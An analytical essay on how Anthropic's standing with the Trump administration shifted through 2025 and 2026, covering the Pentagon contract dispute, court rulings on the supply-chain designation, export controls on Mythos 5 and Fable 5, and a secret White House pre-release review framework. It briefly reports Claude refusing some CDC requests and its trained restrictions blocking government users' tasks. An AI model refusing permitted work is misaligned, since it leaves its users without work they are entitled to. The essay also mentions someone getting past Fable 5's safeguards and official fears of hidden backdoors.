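On 4 September 2025 Trump gave a dinner at the White House for technology leaders. Sam Altman, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, the three other chief executives from the May 2023 meeting, attended, but Amodei was reportedly absent. His absence fits the political explanation, since Anthropic had as good a claim to be a frontier developer as OpenAI. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* that Anthropic, unlike other technology companies, had not sought Trump's favour or hired a "Trump whisperer". However, it is unclear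 whether the White House left Amodei out or he stayed away, and a dinner is a poor measure of access to policymakers.

### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply

The quarrel became public in October 2025, after Jack Clark published a talk in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to listen to people's fears about it. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

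404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks treated Hoffman's support as a reason to distrust the company and accused it of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California.

Sacks disagreed with Anthropic about policy. The company had opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and had supported California's SB 53. But the merits of a complaint about start-ups did not depend on whether Hoffman spoke up, so Sacks's remarks about Hoffman are better evidence that political allegiance affected how the White House saw Anthropic.

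Amodei published a long reply on 21 October. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reported that he stressed that the company agreed with the administration in "key areas of AI policy". He answered the charge about start-ups fairly well, saying that Anthropic had not supported SB 53 until it exempted all but the largest developers. He also cited studies in which Claude was not unusually biased.

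Much of the reply listed examples of cooperation. Anthropic's product chief had attended a White House event on health care, and its head of external affairs had attended one on AI education. 404 Media thought Amodei was grovelling. It also criticised Sacks, saying he had found a better way to shape regulation by working for the president. The list shows that the White House was still inviting Anthropic to events a few months before it tried to cut the company off.

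### The dispute over weapons and surveillance

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a contract. Claude Gov's terms already let the Pentagon use the models for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

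Amodei had a different reason for each. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, though this objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic's concern was that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough until Congress acted.

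The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception. A commander could reasonably object to that. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it could not accept the terms.

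Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military procurement. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

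Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a radical left company on his social network and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. An American company in a contract dispute fits that wording more easily than it fits "adversary".

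Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's wider ban on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to MeriTalk, the two rulings together meant that Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

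In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had warned of hidden backdoors and said that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust Anthropic, a claim they based largely on the company's criticism of them in the press.

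The officials' own conduct also cast doubt on whether they suspected Anthropic of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about motive. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for wanting more regulation of AI. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

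Lin had considered similar incidents and attached little importance to them. In one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the overseas operation.

The party of the president who appointed each judge does not fully explain the rulings. Biden appointed Lin, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Trump appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the majority in Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, but Karen Henderson, who dissented from their ruling, was also a Republican appointee.

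The refusal of a contract term is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, and Lin agreed that the department could choose its own suppliers. It doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator and the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop as well, or why a company that sold boots to the army could not use Claude in its accounts department. Political hostility is a much better explanation for the breadth of the February orders and the language Trump and Hegseth used to announce them.

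It is unknown how Biden's officials would have handled the same refusal. Defence agencies used Claude under the two restrictions while he was president, but Trump's Pentagon also did so until the ban of February 2026.

### Mythos Preview and the June export controls

Officials were talking to Anthropic again within weeks of the ban. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defending computer systems. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model.

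This is the clearest evidence that frontier status mattered regardless of politics. Anthropic had not changed its position on weapons, and a court had just let the Pentagon's exclusion of the company stand. But Anthropic's model could find weaknesses in software that the government depended on, and officials had to deal with Anthropic to learn about the model, even if they liked other companies better.

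On 12 June Anthropic shut off access to two newly released models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Trump administration placed export controls on them. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to approved organisations and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. The technology writer Mike Masnick reported that someone had found a way round the safeguards and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. He also mocked venture capitalists who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models and were now cheering Trump for doing it.

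A week later, after meeting Amodei at the G7 summit, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he no longer saw it as a security threat (Constantin, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*, 2026). By 1 July the administration had lifted the restrictions (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). But it continued to defend the supply-chain designation in court.

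It is hard to tell which explanation fits the June controls. A government worried about hacking might have restricted any developer's model after such a discovery. The administration also reviewed OpenAI and Google models before their release that summer and did not take them off the market. But those reviews came after the trouble with Fable 5, when officials and companies both had reason to settle problems before release.

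### The White House meeting of August 2026

On 4 August the administration invited Anthropic to the White House to review its new framework for examining frontier models before release. Trump had ordered officials on 2 June to write it within 60 days. At the time, the government was telling an appeals court that it could not rely on Anthropic as a supplier.

| | 4 May 2023 | 4 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
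| Host | Vice President Harris | Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Guests | Chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Staff from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies |
| Purpose | To discuss the risks of AI | To review a framework that officials had written |
| Request to companies | Follow two published, nonbinding documents | Voluntarily give the government new models up to 30 days before release |
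| Published afterwards | Guest list, official summary and fact sheet | No text of the framework |

Being included was less of a distinction for Anthropic in 2026 than in 2023, because the group was larger and, The Information reported, the White House had invited staff rather than chief executives. But the 2026 discussions were more serious, since they covered a procedure that could affect when the companies released their products. In 2023 the companies had mostly listened to officials and promised to keep talking.

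Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the framework's terms from people familiar with them. It applies to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, possibly using classified tests. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and the government holds it in a high-security environment during the review. Even the developer's staff may have only limited access to it.

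This goes further than what officials obtained in 2023, when the White House asked companies only to arrange their own testing. It resembles what Rishi Sunak wanted at Bletchley Park, except that Sunak announced his plan publicly. Trump's order also states that the framework is not a licensing requirement. After June, Anthropic had reason to doubt how much protection that statement gave, because the government had found a way to take the company's models off the market ten days after Trump signed the order.

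### Complaints about secrecy

Reporters could not attend the 2023 meeting either, but the White House published an account of it and the documents it wanted companies to follow. In 2026 it kept its AI model evaluation framework secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, made a similar complaint.

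People who usually want less regulation also objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, was sponsoring a bill that would require a civilian agency to do the work in the open.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the details of the tests secret, because they could help a developer train a model to pass or show an attacker what the government is worried about. The government also withheld the definition of a covered model and the list of "trusted partners" who get early access, and the case for keeping those secret is much weaker. A company can't decide whether to take part in a voluntary scheme without knowing whether the scheme applies to it.

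Smaller developers outside the discussion of the framework feared that a few dominant companies were shaping rules for the whole market. Forlini reported that a variety of smaller companies attended, but Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room for that discussion. Both accounts may be right if officials admitted only some of the guests to it.

The framework also appears to leave out open models. This might help their developers, who would face fewer delays while trying to catch up. But some developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government had examined, and they did not know whether they could submit their own. The omission is also odd on security grounds, because the Chinese models that most worry officials in Washington have open weights.

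Developers of open models also had less access in May 2023. Hugging Face and Stability AI agreed to the public test at DEF CON but were not at the Roosevelt Room meeting. The distinction between open and closed models favoured Anthropic under both presidents, and a secret review of closed models suits a company that sells them. Nobody has shown that Anthropic asked for open models to be left out.

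### What officials needed from Anthropic

Neither political favour nor frontier status fully explains Anthropic's access. Political favour alone would not have produced the talks about Mythos in April, seven weeks after Trump told every agency to stop using Claude. It also fits poorly with the $200 million agreement that the Pentagon made with Anthropic six months into Trump's term, since the company had never courted him. But if access depended only on frontier status, Trump would not have banned Anthropic from the whole government on the same day that the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI, another frontier developer.

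The events make more sense if Anthropic's frontier status determined whether officials dealt with it, and politics affected how they treated it. Officials could not ignore the company for long because they needed to know what its models could do. They could still consult it or coerce it, and in 2026 they did both. A government has no reason to restrict a weak model, so by this account the export controls also resulted from Anthropic's importance.

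This also suggests that the 2023 invitations were less secure than Anthropic's position in 2026. In May 2023 Claude had been out for only seven weeks, no agency depended on it, and other companies could have told officials much the same about chatbots. A hostile White House could have left Amodei off the list and lost almost nothing. Three years later, a review of frontier models would have had a large gap without Anthropic.

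Personal relations also mattered, even within one administration. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke several times with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, which helped repair Anthropic's relationship with the administration. In an interview on 1 September, Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." The next day he introduced Brown to ministers from the G20 countries, and Brown praised a post by Trump about data centres (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*, Axios). Lutnick may have meant that Anthropic had improved its security, offered political support or both. Brown's praise fits the prediction that a company regains favour by pleasing the president, though Anthropic had also spent June fixing the fault that led to the controls.

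### Anthropic's standing in late 2026

Trump had a late dinner with Amodei on 27 September, two days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. The *Washington Post*, quoted in Goddard's *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (2026), described it as their first one-on-one meeting. They met even though Trump had spent weeks dismissing Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) noted that Trump had rejected the safeguards Amodei wanted.

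Amodei's dinner with the president did not end the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which remains, in law, a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.
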